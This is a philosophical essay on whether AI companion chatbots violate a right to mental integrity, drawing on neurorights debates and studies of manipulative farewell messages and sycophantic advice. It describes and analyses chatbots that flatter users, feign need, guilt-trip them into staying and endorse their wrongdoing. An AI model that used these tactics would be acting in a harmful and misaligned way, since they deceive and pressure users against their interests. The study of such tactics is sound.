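Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also think that talk of rights gives consent too much importance. If the wrong is acting without permission, then permission seems to make everything acceptable, which they think is a mistake. The objection matters for companion apps because almost everyone who uses one chose to install it. But it counts against treating consent as sufficient, which a defender of mental integrity doesn't have to do. People may also have agreed to less than the company assumes.

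They also object that the concept often conflates influencing a brain with extracting information from it. An app that detects grief in someone's messages has obtained private information, while one that deepens the grief has changed the person, and the remedies would be quite different. But this is a flaw in particular definitions, such as Lavazza's. Cassinadri's definition avoids it by keeping mental privacy separate.

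### Is the right superfluous?

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel's remaining objection is the most serious. They argue that existing concepts can explain what is wrong with most violations of mental integrity, and they list autonomy, manipulation, privacy, bodily rights, surveillance, harm and exploitation of vulnerabilities. They think policymakers should either use these concepts or settle on a narrower, more rigorous definition of the right.

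Even some supporters of mental integrity accept part of this. *A healthcare approach to mental integrity* (Wajnerman-Paz et al., 2024) argues that definitions based on control make mental integrity indistinguishable from autonomy, so it bases its own definition on healthy mental function.

Zuk's worry about people who aren't autonomous is a reason to think that autonomy can't explain every wrong done to a person's mind. A toddler or a person with advanced dementia may not be able to govern their life by their own values, so a chatbot can't wrong them by undermining that ability, but it can still tamper with their minds. Zuk therefore grounds mental integrity in simpler capacities for feeling, thinking and willing. Each capacity gives a person fundamental interests that deserve protection even if they never become autonomous.

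A critic could rightly say that a talking toy that kept a two-year-old frightened would simply be harming the child. A toy that kept the child placid all day is harder to classify, since the child isn't suffering and has no autonomous choices for the toy to override. On Zuk's account, the child at least has an interest in having feelings that work properly. The critic could reply that the toy harms the child's development, but that reply relies on much the same interest.

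Aas answers the objection that a right to mental integrity is superfluous by arguing that the mind's protected boundary differs from those that define people's rights over their bodies, selves or lives. If so, those other rights, even taken together, would not fully protect the mind. But the argument needs a clear description of the mental boundary, and Aas says only what that description would have to include.

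Another way to show that a right isn't superfluous is to find something that only it explains. Mendlow's *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018) offers an example from criminal law. Almost everyone agrees that the state shouldn't punish people for mere thoughts, and the usual explanation is that thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. Mendlow argues that a firm intention to kill can be as dangerous, blameworthy and provable as conduct the law already punishes, such as reckless driving.

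Mendlow's alternative explanation of why the state may not punish intentions combines two principles. The state may punish people for breaking a rule only if it could, in principle, directly force them to follow it. And forcing someone to give up an intention would mean controlling their mind, which violates their right to mental integrity. If this is the best explanation, the right to mental integrity accounts for a limit on punishment that the harm principle and the rules of evidence can't explain. However, Mendlow's right protects people only from "direct and forcible manipulation", so it has little bearing on a persuasive chatbot.

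### Do existing human rights already cover the mind?

The legal version of the complaint is that declaring too many human rights weakens existing ones, which is called rights inflation. Ienca and Andorno anticipated this objection and tested their four proposed rights against criteria from Philip Alston, a scholar of international law. According to Alston, a new human right should reflect a fundamentally important social value, be able to attract wide international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. It should also fit existing human rights law without merely repeating it. Ienca and Andorno thought their proposed rights met these criteria.

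In *Novel Neurorights*, Bublitz (2022) concludes that none of the rights proposed by the Neurorights Initiative, the campaign associated with Rafael Yuste, meets the quality criteria for new human rights. Bublitz argues that the proposal encourages rights inflation, treats neuroscience as more exceptional than it is, and comes close to equating people with their brains. The paper therefore says that countries shouldn't adopt the rights and that campaigners should stop lobbying for them. Bublitz still supports legal protection for the mind, having earlier argued with Merkel for a right to mental self-determination, but wants lawyers to provide it by developing existing rights.

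Existing human rights law already offers several protections for the mind. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* points out that the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities and the EU Charter both protect mental integrity by name. The European Court of Human Rights has held that the right to private life covers a person's "physical and psychological integrity". The lawyer Susie Alegre argues that freedom of thought already includes a right not to have one's thoughts or opinions manipulated. According to *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, most of the literature holds that established rights cover most foreseeable uses of neurotechnology, which makes a separate category of rights largely redundant for protecting individuals.

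The treaties that name mental integrity don't define it, and courts haven't clearly settled its scope. The objection that a new right would duplicate existing ones is therefore a strong reason not to add another declaration, but it says little against working out what the existing ones mean. Kellmeyer argues that existing human rights are sufficient, but that governments need to connect them to specific laws people can use in court. This middle position seems sensible, because someone who thinks a companion app has manipulated them would gain little from a fifth document that mentions the mind, and more from a rule that identified which techniques are unacceptable.

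### Could it be a privilege instead of a claim?

Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, thinks that supporters of neurorights have mistaken the kind of right they are talking about. The argument uses the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claims and privileges. A claim always comes with a duty for someone else. If an author has a claim to credit for their work, anyone who uses it has a duty to acknowledge them. A privilege is a permission to do something. Other people have no claim that the holder refrain from doing it, but the privilege doesn't give them a duty not to interfere.

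Rainey argues that mental integrity and cognitive liberty make sense only as privileges, meaning that people are free to look after their own minds and others are free to try to change them. If people had a duty not to interfere with anyone's thinking, a logic teacher would breach it by correcting a student's mistake, and so would a passer-by who tells someone that the number 9 bus doesn't go where they think it does. In Rainey's view, ordinary standards of reasoning and conversation provide most of the protection, because listeners can judge how seriously to take a speaker. Where neurotechnology creates new risks, Rainey would rely on data protection law.

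The bus example shows that there is no duty to avoid all influence, but there may still be a duty to avoid some kinds. People have a right to bodily integrity even though a tap on the shoulder doesn't violate it. Similarly, the teacher and the passer-by don't violate the right to mental integrity as Douglas defines it, because both give their listener a reason to think again.

Rainey also considers an evil hypnotist who makes a victim commit a burglary, but dismisses the example as unrealistic. Rainey adds that the law could treat the hypnosis as physical assault or coercion anyway, since it works by exploiting the victim's perception and brain function. But a bedtime story also reaches the brain through the senses, and if that were enough to make hypnosis an assault, a great deal of conversation would be assault too. The important difference seems to be what hypnosis does to the victim's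 mind.

Even so, Rainey's argument sets a useful test. Anyone who says a companion app violated a user's mental integrity should be able to name the duty the company broke. "Don't use sounds that change users' moods without telling them" would pass this test, but "don't influence users" would not. Ordinary conversational standards can protect people only from influences they can notice.

### A companion app that secretly cheers people up

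A hidden mood-altering sound is a good test of whether the right is superfluous. Suppose the maker of a companion app that speaks aloud discovers that a faint tone beneath the voice makes most listeners slightly happier for an hour or two, and adds the tone without telling anyone. The tone doesn't make people use the app for longer, spend more money or believe anything false. It is the same for everyone, so the company doesn't need any information about individual users. When it stops, there are no after-effects.

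Several concepts on Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel's list clearly don't apply. Nobody is harmed, and the company isn't spying on anyone or exploiting a weakness for profit. The tone affects the body no more than ordinary speech does.

Deception comes closer to explaining the wrong. Users who feel better will probably credit the conversation, and if the company advertises that talking to its app improves people's moods, it is misleading them. If it says nothing, it is concealing a fact but not lying. Concealment is usually wrong only when the other person was entitled to know, and companies don't owe their users an account of every design decision. So if users are entitled to know about the tone, that is presumably because it acts on their minds in a way they would want to control, which is the concern that deception was supposed to replace.

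Whether the app manipulates its users depends on the theory of manipulation. Douglas notes that on some influential accounts, manipulators have to cause a state of mind that is false, irrational or open to some other criticism, and mild cheerfulness usually isn't any of these. On a theory that counts any hidden influence as manipulation, the app manipulates everyone who uses it, and the older concept of manipulation covers the case completely. Douglas avoids relying on manipulation partly because philosophers disagree so much about its boundaries, and partly because it may be too varied for a single right to protect against it. The worry about boundaries is reasonable, but the boundaries of mental interference aren't settled either.

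Autonomy covers much of what is left. A happier user might text an old partner or accept an invitation they would have declined, so the app's tone influences decisions that should be theirs. Douglas could exclude such effects only by imagining dreams that Lucien never remembers, but people using a companion app are awake, and their moods affect what they do next.

That leaves cases where the system's tone changes a user's mood but no decision depends on it. The tone gives the user no reason to feel better and nothing to assess. If this is still wrong, the only existing concepts that fully explain why are the broadest theories of manipulation.

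The wrong is probably minor in most cases. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short piece about the book, Douglas (2026) suggests that how serious an interference is may depend on how important the altered mental state was. A state can be important because many others depend on it, or because the person regards it as important, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. By this measure, losing an hour of grief on the anniversary of a death might matter a good deal, even to someone who felt better for it, while losing an hour of vague gloom hardly matters.

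Philosophers would also disagree about what to call this remaining wrong. For Douglas, it violates the right against mental interference. Cassinadri would say it violates only cognitive liberty, since it does no harm. *The Right to Mental Autonomy: Its Nature and Scope* defines mental autonomy as a right to form attitudes in the light of reasons, which would make the tone a violation of autonomy after all. In each case, the company's engineers would be told to disclose the tone to users or remove it.

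## Can a conversation interfere with a mind in the way the right forbids?

A chatbot influences its users mostly through words that they read and understand, unlike a hidden tone that lifts someone's mood without giving them anything to think about. If reading and understanding an influence is enough to keep control over it, then an ordinary conversation can't violate a right to mental integrity, even if it turns out badly.

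### Direct and indirect influence

Bublitz and Merkel, who proposed the right to mental self-determination, divide influences on the mind into direct and indirect ones. A direct intervention, such as a drug or an electrode, reaches the brain by a route other than perception. An indirect intervention is something a person sees or hears, which then passes through their ordinary psychological processes. Conversation and psychotherapy are indirect, and so is every message a chatbot sends.

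Bublitz and Merkel think this distinction matters because people have more control over what they perceive. Cassinadri summarises their view of control as the capacity to detect an influence, filter it, engage with it and counteract it. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a user's sister resents them. The user can notice the suggestion, remember that the sister drove three hours to help them move house, and reject it. Someone whose drink contains a drug that makes them suspicious of everybody has no such opportunity.

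Bublitz and Merkel also point out that people who influence others indirectly are often exercising a freedom of their own. Douglas's *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation* quotes their remark that people may paint their houses or design their shops as they like, even though this changes visitors' minds. Secretly spraying someone with the hormone oxytocin isn't normally an exercise of a legally protected freedom. A company could argue that giving its chatbot a warm writing style is more like decorating a shop. Bublitz and Merkel would still weigh that freedom against the user's, so the argument doesn't settle the matter in the company's favour.

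Zohny and colleagues, who reject directness as a moral test, also point out that it is hard to define. If an electrode has to touch the neurons it stimulates, then magnetic stimulation through the skull isn't direct. To show what does matter, they describe three ways in which someone might come to believe that the Earth is flat:

- **Speech.** Someone argues that the Earth is flat. The listener hears the words, interprets them and considers how far to trust the speaker.
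- **The same words by brain stimulation.** The listener "hears" the same argument because a device stimulates their auditory cortex, and no sound reaches their ears.
- **An installed belief.** A device stimulates whatever parts of the brain it has to, and the person comes to believe that the Earth is flat without ever considering the idea.

Stimulating someone's auditory cortex so that they hear an argument acts directly on the brain, but they can still reject the argument as freely as if they had heard it in conversation. Only installing the belief itself would bypass their reasoning, because they would have no chance to assess it. In an experiment with brain-to-brain signals, two players of a game like Tetris sometimes deliberately sent a third player false signals, so the third player had to decide whether to believe them.

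The flat-earth cases show that some direct interventions leave reasoning intact. But a critic of chatbots needs to show that something a person plainly perceives can bypass their reasoning, and these cases don't show that.

### Seeing an influence without being able to resist it

Douglas describes two prisons. In one, the superintendent reduces violence by spraying the corridors with a visible, harmless substance that weakens extreme aggressive impulses. In the other, the superintendent gets the same result by painting the corridors a soothing green. Both announce what they are doing, and the effects are equally strong and long-lasting. Douglas expects most people to find the spray objectionable, but thinks the paint seems innocuous.

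Part of what is wrong with the calming spray appears to be its effect on the mind, which the paint also has. The obvious explanation, that the spray enters the prisoners' bodies, therefore seems incomplete. Douglas argues for this much as with the barista's two drugs. A spray that stops prisoners from passing on a virus, and has no mental effects, seems less objectionable even though it also enters their bodies.

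The prisoners can see the paint, but this gives them hardly any more control over its effect than they have over the spray's. As Douglas notes, they could avoid looking at the walls only by keeping their eyes shut for hours, and wearing a gas mask to block the spray would be a similar burden. They can't look at the walls and decide not to see green. Nor can they directly stop the colour from calming them, since Douglas assumes that it works through "a brute subconscious process".

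This leaves three options, all of which Douglas finds awkward. People could accept that the spray's mental effects are no more troubling than the paint's. They could decide that the paint is a serious problem too, which would make much interior design morally questionable. Or they could insist on a moral difference that nobody can explain.

A chatbot's reply often contains an argument, with claims the reader can check, such as that most people sleep badly before an exam. It often also has features that, like the green paint, may soothe the reader without giving them any reason to be calm, such as a gentle rhythm, the use of their name and its arrival within two seconds. Bublitz and Merkel's account of control fits the claims well but may not fit these other features at all.

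### Two ways to define bypassing

Under Douglas's more recent definition, the right covers influences that work through processes insensitive to reasons, and these can include things that people perceive. *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), a summary from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where Douglas works, adds that the change to the mind has to be significant.

A process is sensitive to reasons if it would have gone differently had the reasons been different. A weather forecast makes someone expect rain, but the expectation fades if they learn the forecast is from last week. Loot boxes, by contrast, strengthen a player's desire to keep playing whether or not the player has a good reason to continue.

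Ratoff (2024), in *The Right to Mental Autonomy*, sets a stricter standard. The two definitions give the same result for secret drugs and subliminal messages, but Ratoff's right to form attitudes in the light of reasons also protects people against all advertising and nudging that doesn't give reasons. Ratoff holds that only methods that engage a person's rational faculties are fully permissible. By that standard, the green corridors are at least somewhat wrong, and so is pumping the smell of bread towards a supermarket's entrance.

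Douglas's definition is narrower, since it covers only significant changes, and only some of the actions that work through insensitive processes. These limits respond to the objection that violations would be everywhere. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, a progress report on Douglas's research project, calls this the most important objection to the right.

Each definition creates a problem for someone evaluating a chatbot. Many apps show three moving dots while the system prepares a reply, which makes it feel as if somebody is typing. The dots give the user no reason to feel accompanied, so Ratoff's definition seems to count them as interference. On Douglas's definition they are probably too trivial to matter, but the evaluator then has to judge how much a design must change a person for the change to be significant.

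Both definitions also depend on which mental processes count as reasoning. People make most decisions with quick rules of thumb, such as sticking with the default option. In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas argues mainly against the philosopher Andreas Schmidt, who defends such rules as rational. Schmidt considers a way of deciding rational in a given environment if it reliably helps the person achieve their ends there. On this view, a cafeteria may make its customers more rational by putting healthy food at eye level, where they are more likely to pick it.

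Douglas objects that this defence applies too widely. Suppose a prison cafeteria is so cool that prisoners drink too little, so the staff spray a hormone into the air that makes the prisoners thirsty. Thirst is normally a reliable guide to when people need water, so on Schmidt's account the hormone also improves the prisoners' rationality. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents.

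Schmidt's account is still useful here because it draws attention to the environment. Among people, it is sensible to trust someone who listens patiently and remembers what they heard, because patience takes effort and usually indicates that the listener cares. A chatbot can be patient with millions of users at once, so its patience is much weaker evidence of care, and the same rule is less reliable when users apply it to a chatbot. A designer can therefore ask what each friendly feature normally indicates, and whether it still indicates that when a machine produces it.

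### Are some chatbots "quasi-neurotechnologies"?

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero argues more directly that chatbots can threaten mental integrity. In MediaLaws' *When the brain is the target*, Mantelero argues that some chatbots and social networks are close enough to brain technology to count as "quasi-neurotechnologies". Their makers design them around how the brain works to influence behaviour in a targeted way. These systems can also change how the brain works without touching it, for instance by affecting how dopamine acts and so causing addiction. Mantelero thinks UNESCO underestimates these effects by treating brain interfaces as the defining feature of neurotechnology.

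Everything people say to one another changes the brain. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, agree with Bublitz that any intervention, whether a drug, brain stimulation or talking therapy, first causes a physical process in the brain. A person who remembers this sentence tomorrow will have a slightly different brain because of it. So changing its users' brains doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a letter.

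Mantelero says that lawyers need a threshold for when an interference becomes relevant, because so many stimuli affect the brain. Mantelero thinks a design has undoubtedly crossed that threshold in cases of addiction and in cases where someone's mental illness worsened until they died.

These cases are clearly the most worrying, but a large effect isn't enough to show interference. Zohny and colleagues imagine someone whose loved one sincerely tells them they are a disappointment. The remark might devastate them for years, and saying it is rarely justified, but nobody thinks people have a right never to hear such things. Addiction seems different because the addicted person's desire no longer responds to their reasons for stopping. If that is why addictive chatbots cross the threshold, then the bypassing criterion already explains the interference, and comparing chatbots with neurotechnology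 adds little.

The label is useful as a reminder that a company that can test thousands of phrasings on its users and keep the most effective ones may be able to influence people much more reliably than a single speaker could. That would weaken Ienca and Andorno's case for setting speech aside, but greater effectiveness would not by itself turn an argument into another kind of influence.

### Feelings that respond to reasons

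Emotion makes the bypassing criterion harder to apply. People often contrast feeling with reasoning, and if that contrast were right, every comforting message would bypass the user's reasoning.

But feelings can also respond to reasons. Someone who hears growling behind a door has a reason to be afraid, and when they find out it is a recording, the fear usually goes away. In Douglas's example from the same imaginary prison, the superintendent might, instead of using the spray, run classes in which prisoners read literature that inspires empathy for victims of violence. If the prisoners became less violent as a result, their feelings would have changed because they had engaged with what they read. Douglas thinks this is plausibly less problematic than the spray, although in both cases the superintendent set out to change how the prisoners feel.

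An emotional appeal can work through a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. Suppose someone is miserable after failing to get a job, and a chatbot tells them that the company interviewed forty people and called back only three, including them. That is a reason to be less disappointed. If they later discovered that the company had called everyone back, the consolation would probably stop working, which is a sign that it had depended on their reasoning.

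A soothing tone can lift a person's mood whether or not the reassurance is true. Replies usually contain both reasons and tone, so there may be no clear answer to whether a message as a whole bypassed reasoning. It is more useful to ask how much of the effect would remain if the reasons were removed or the user learned they were false.

Some users' feelings seem to persist after that discovery. The respondent to the Elon survey who felt cared for by AI didn't believe that it cared, which is the fact that would justify the feeling. This is a little like an optical illusion in which two lines still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them equal. The feeling's persistence suggests that at least part of it comes from a process that doesn't respond to reasons.

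But that can't be enough for a violation. People cry at films about characters they know to be invented, and no one thinks the director has wronged them. They chose to be moved, and the sadness has usually gone by the time they get home. An attachment to a chatbot may last for years and affect whom the user spends their evenings with. Whether the attachment violates a right depends on how it came about, how significant the change is, and what the user agreed to.

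### Five things a chatbot might do

Critics of AI companions accuse them of manipulation more often than of bypassing reasoning. The two ideas overlap, but Cassinadri notes that no account of manipulation is universally accepted.

One popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) cites the legal scholar Helen Norton, who defines manipulation as covertly influencing a listener's decisions for the manipulator's own advantage. On this view, manipulation differs from coercion, which is obvious to its victim, and from deception, which involves a false claim.

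Other philosophers think manipulation consists in trickery or pressure. A trickster gets someone to make a mistake in what they believe, feel or want. Someone who uses pressure makes a choice unpleasant, for example by sulking, but doesn't go as far as a threat. On a third view, manipulators use whatever produces the effect they want, without caring whether it helps the other person see what they have reason to do.

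To compare these accounts, suppose that a publisher has just rejected a user's novel, and the user tells a chatbot about it. The chatbot might do any of the following:

- **Honest consolation.** It says, truthfully, that publishers reject most manuscripts and that one rejection says little about a book.
- **Flattery.** It says that the novel is brilliant, although the chapters the user has shared have obvious problems.
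- **Guilt at parting.** When the user says goodnight, it replies that it had hoped they would stay a little longer.
- **Feigned need.** It says that it gets frightened when the user is away and needs them to come back tomorrow.
- **Unpredictable reward.** It answers most messages in an ordinary way but now and then sends an unusually tender one, on a random schedule that the company chose because it keeps people checking the app.

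| Behaviour | Hidden influence? | Trickery or pressure? | Careless about reasons? | Bypasses reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest consolation | No | No | Depends on the design | Mostly not |
| Flattery | Yes, if the user takes it as an honest opinion | Trickery | Yes | Mostly not |
| Guilt at parting | Only the purpose is hidden | Pressure | Yes | In some users |
| Feigned need | Yes, if the user believes it | Trickery, and some pressure | Yes | In some users |
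| Unpredictable reward | Yes, unless the company discloses it | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

On the carelessness account, whether honest consolation is harmless depends on whether the speaker offers it because it is true, which the user can't see. A friend mentions the publisher's high rejection rate because it is true and relevant. A chatbot trained to win users' approval might say the same thing to every disappointed writer, including one whose publisher accepts nearly everything. If so, it was honest only by luck. An evaluator could test for this by changing the facts and seeing whether the consolation changes too.

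Flattery counts as manipulation on all three accounts, but it mostly doesn't bypass reasoning. The writer treats the praise as evidence, wonders whether it is sincere and perhaps asks which chapter was best. They are reasoning normally, but from false information. A right that protected people only from influence that bypasses reasoning would miss much sycophancy, which older rules against deception handle better. The exception is a writer who stops believing the praise but keeps coming back because it feels good.

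Guilt at parting is hard to explain on the hidden-influence account, because the user can see exactly what the chatbot is doing. Defenders of the account can reply that the commercial purpose is hidden, but a user who knows that the company profits from longer conversations may still feel guilty, just as people feel guilty about a relative whose sulking they understand. The pressure account explains this case more easily. The guilt also bypasses reasoning if the user is sure that the chatbot has no feelings and stays up for another hour anyway, but not if they think they have hurt its feelings, because they are then responding to an apparent reason.

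A chatbot that feigns need also makes a false claim about itself, assuming it doesn't really get frightened. A user who believes the claim and comes back out of pity is responding reasonably to what the chatbot told them, so the wrong in that case is deception.

Unpredictable reward fits the bypassing criterion best. Even if the company published the schedule, hid nothing and left no user with a false belief, the habit might still form, much as people who know the odds still play slot machines. Douglas's point about loot boxes should therefore also apply to tender messages sent on a random schedule. It wouldn't apply to all variation in a chatbot's replies, since language models normally choose their words partly at random. The objection applies only when a company adjusts the variation to make people want to return.

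### Manipulation without a manipulator

Norton's definition assumes a speaker who wants something, and a chatbot may not want anything. Cheong proposes a definition that doesn't require intention, in which AI manipulation is a system's subtle and covert influence on a user's thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the user's full awareness. Cheong leaves out intention because many people shape a chatbot's behaviour, including those who supply the data, train the model and run the service, and the system may end up steering users in a direction that none of them chose.

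This definition has the practical advantage that nobody has to prove a motive. But it is very broad, since it includes subtle changes as well as significant ones. A chatbot would be manipulating its users if they gradually picked up its frequent use of semicolons. Cheong accepts that eliminating AI manipulation entirely is unrealistic, which is certainly true under a definition this broad.

A narrower solution is to keep the idea of fault and look for it in the company's conduct. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to maximise return visits, and training produces needy farewells because they bring users back. No employee wrote the farewells or wanted anyone to feel guilty. Still, the company chose the goal and didn't check how the system was achieving it, which is very close to what the carelessness account describes. If the company then learns about the farewells and keeps them, their effect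 is hardly accidental.

The right against mental interference depends less on motive. Douglas's definition concerns how an action changes someone's mind, and the barista who secretly put an antidepressant in a customer's coffee meant well. A company acts when it releases a chatbot, so it could infringe the right even if the chatbot has no intentions.

### Small influences over many months

All five behaviours involve messages that an evaluator could identify in a transcript, but some of the most worrying changes may come from hundreds of conversations in which no message looks wrong.

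Cheong lists gradual, cumulative influence among the features of AI manipulation because people find it harder to detect and counteract. But slow change can also leave people with more control, as long as they notice it. In an example from Zohny and colleagues, an introverted person on a long and difficult journey begins talking to strangers. Since the habit develops slowly, they have a chance to notice it, consider whether it suits them and drop it if it doesn't. Brain stimulation that made them more outgoing would take that chance away.

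Whether months of conversation bypass reasoning also depends on how they change the user. Suppose someone complains about their partner most evenings, and the chatbot always focuses on the partner's faults. Everything it says is true, and the user considers each point before accepting it. After six months, they think much less of their partner. The user had a reason for each change of opinion, so the conversations didn't bypass their reasoning, even taken together. The problem is that the user heard only one side, which is better described as misleading selection, a familiar wrong, than as mental interference.

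Now suppose that the chatbot responds warmly whenever the user is anxious, until they reach for their phone before noticing the anxiety. Nobody has given them a reason to do this. Each evening strengthens the association slightly, and the urge grows whether or not the conversations help. Together, the replies do bypass reasoning, although each is unobjectionable on its own. Douglas's definition can cover this because it applies to processes, which can take months. Loot boxes also depend on repetition, since opening one does very little.

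The significance threshold keeps this from condemning most habits, such as putting on a radio programme every morning without thinking. It also seems relevant whether people can change a habit once they notice it. A listener who learns that the programme makes them late for work can usually switch it off, so their behaviour still responds to reasons even if they formed the habit without any.

Slow influence also makes it hard to decide which changes to count. Douglas imagines slipping a mood-boosting drug into someone's coffee. The person feels less gloomy and, partly as a result, develops a passion for model trains over the following days. Douglas isn't sure whether the wrongness of the interference depends only on how important the gloom was or also on how important the new passion is. The same uncertainty applies to a chatbot that soothes someone every night without giving them reasons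 to feel better. If they gradually stop calling their friends because they no longer feel lonely, an evaluator who counts only direct effects will record a few hundred small improvements in mood, while one who also counts indirect effects will record the loss of the friendships too.

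## What have studies found about how chatbots move feeling and belief?

Chatbots can change what people feel, believe and do, at least for a short time. It is harder to tell whether they do so by bypassing reasoning, because most researchers have compared one kind of chatbot with another and recorded only the difference in outcome. Some experiments offer clues because researchers varied only one feature, such as the warmth of a reply, the facts in it or what people believed about its source. If an effect remains without the warm tone but disappears without the facts, the chatbot probably worked by giving people reasons.

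### Farewells that keep people talking

Some companion apps try to stop users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps reply to a goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with each app and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two coders classified them independently.

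Across five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can evidently operate without them.

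These rates don't show who is responsible. Users create the characters on Character.AI, for instance, so some of the clinginess of the popular characters the researchers talked to may come from the users who wrote them. The tactic can also only occur when a user says goodbye. In three collections of real chatbot conversations, users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

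De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In their main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Replied out of curiosity | Replied politely |
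|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | – | – |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 100% | 22% |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 13% | 44% |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 24% | 39% |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 11% | 55% |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 2% | 54% |

The last two columns cover only people who kept writing, and one reply could count as both curious and polite.

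All five tactics had a statistically significant effect. The paper's headline result is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the multiple is so large because people who got a friendly goodbye wrote almost nothing afterwards. Even the most effective reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer.

Participants also rated how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt just after Jessie's reply. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect is due to each feeling. Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages people sent under all five tactics, but none of the extra time they spent, probably because they wrote back briefly to object. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain any of the effects.

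The result for guilt counts against critics' view that companion apps keep people talking by making them feel bad about leaving, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. The experiment is therefore little guide to how someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year would react. Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" message worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but that message works through curiosity rather than guilt. Mediation analysis is also fairly weak evidence about causes, because the researchers could randomly assign the farewells but not participants' feelings.

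The curiosity message does not seem to have bypassed people's reasoning. Being told there is more to hear is a reason to stay for a moment, and people typically replied by asking what it was. If Jessie had nothing to tell them, the message was a trick, which is a more familiar wrong than bypassing reasoning. De Freitas (2026), in a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity keeps people in the chat less when they perceive a manipulative intent. Perceiving that intent gives them a reason to distrust the message, so its influence is at least partly sensitive to reasons.

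That defence helps only people who notice the intent. Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good" at detecting this tactic. Yet in the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and, on average, rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Both could be true if people recognise the tactic when a researcher asks about it but don't think about it during a chat. Participants were no more inclined to give up an app that used the curiosity message than one that said a plain goodbye, although they rated the message as more manipulative. The needy and coercive messages put them off strongly.

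Politeness is the best candidate for bypassing. The researchers coded 250 continued conversations and found a courteous reply in about 43% of them. One participant told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". People are courteous at parting out of a habit that protects others' feelings, and these participants seem to have followed it without checking whether the chatbot had feelings, even though they knew it was an AI. That fits Douglas's idea of a process that doesn't respond to reasons. However, a few extra seconds of courtesy would fall below any sensible significance threshold, and three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, so the tactics delayed their exit but didn't change their minds.

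### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence on sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 language models endorse what a user has done. One source was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. Across all the material, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

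Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight rounds of live chat.

Affirmation made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or put things right. On seven-point scales, participants who read an affirming reply about an imagined quarrel rated themselves 2.07 and 1.55 points more in the right than those who read a critical one. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 1.34 and 1.04 points lower. In the live chats, where participants discussed their own quarrels, a single conversation produced smaller differences of 1.03 points in how right they felt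 and 0.49 points in willingness to repair the relationship.

Some details of the experiments are relevant to bypassing. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote the replies in either a warm, human style or a neutral, mechanical one, and the style made no significant difference to either outcome. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, which again made no difference. But the replies had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

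This pattern suggests that people treated the reply as a second opinion. It is reasonable to give an impartial adviser's opinion more weight than a partisan's, but the participants were wrong to think the chatbot was impartial. In an exploratory analysis, the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's perspective. The participants seem to have reasoned from poor evidence, like the user whose chatbot only ever discusses a partner's faults.

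Another possibility is that people believe praise because it is pleasant. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two explanations in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. One-sided facts drove that change, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants also thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones heavily biased. This is worrying even if the chatbots didn't bypass participants' reasoning, because people can't correct for a bias they haven't noticed.

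In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin objects that Cheng and colleagues' comparisons don't show how sycophantic chatbots affect people overall. In one experiment, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic model to see the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference between the two chatbots' effects may therefore come from the disapproving one lowering people's confidence. The human baseline came from strangers on the internet and professional advice columnists, but without a chatbot, many people would have asked a spouse or a friend, who might take their side just as readily.

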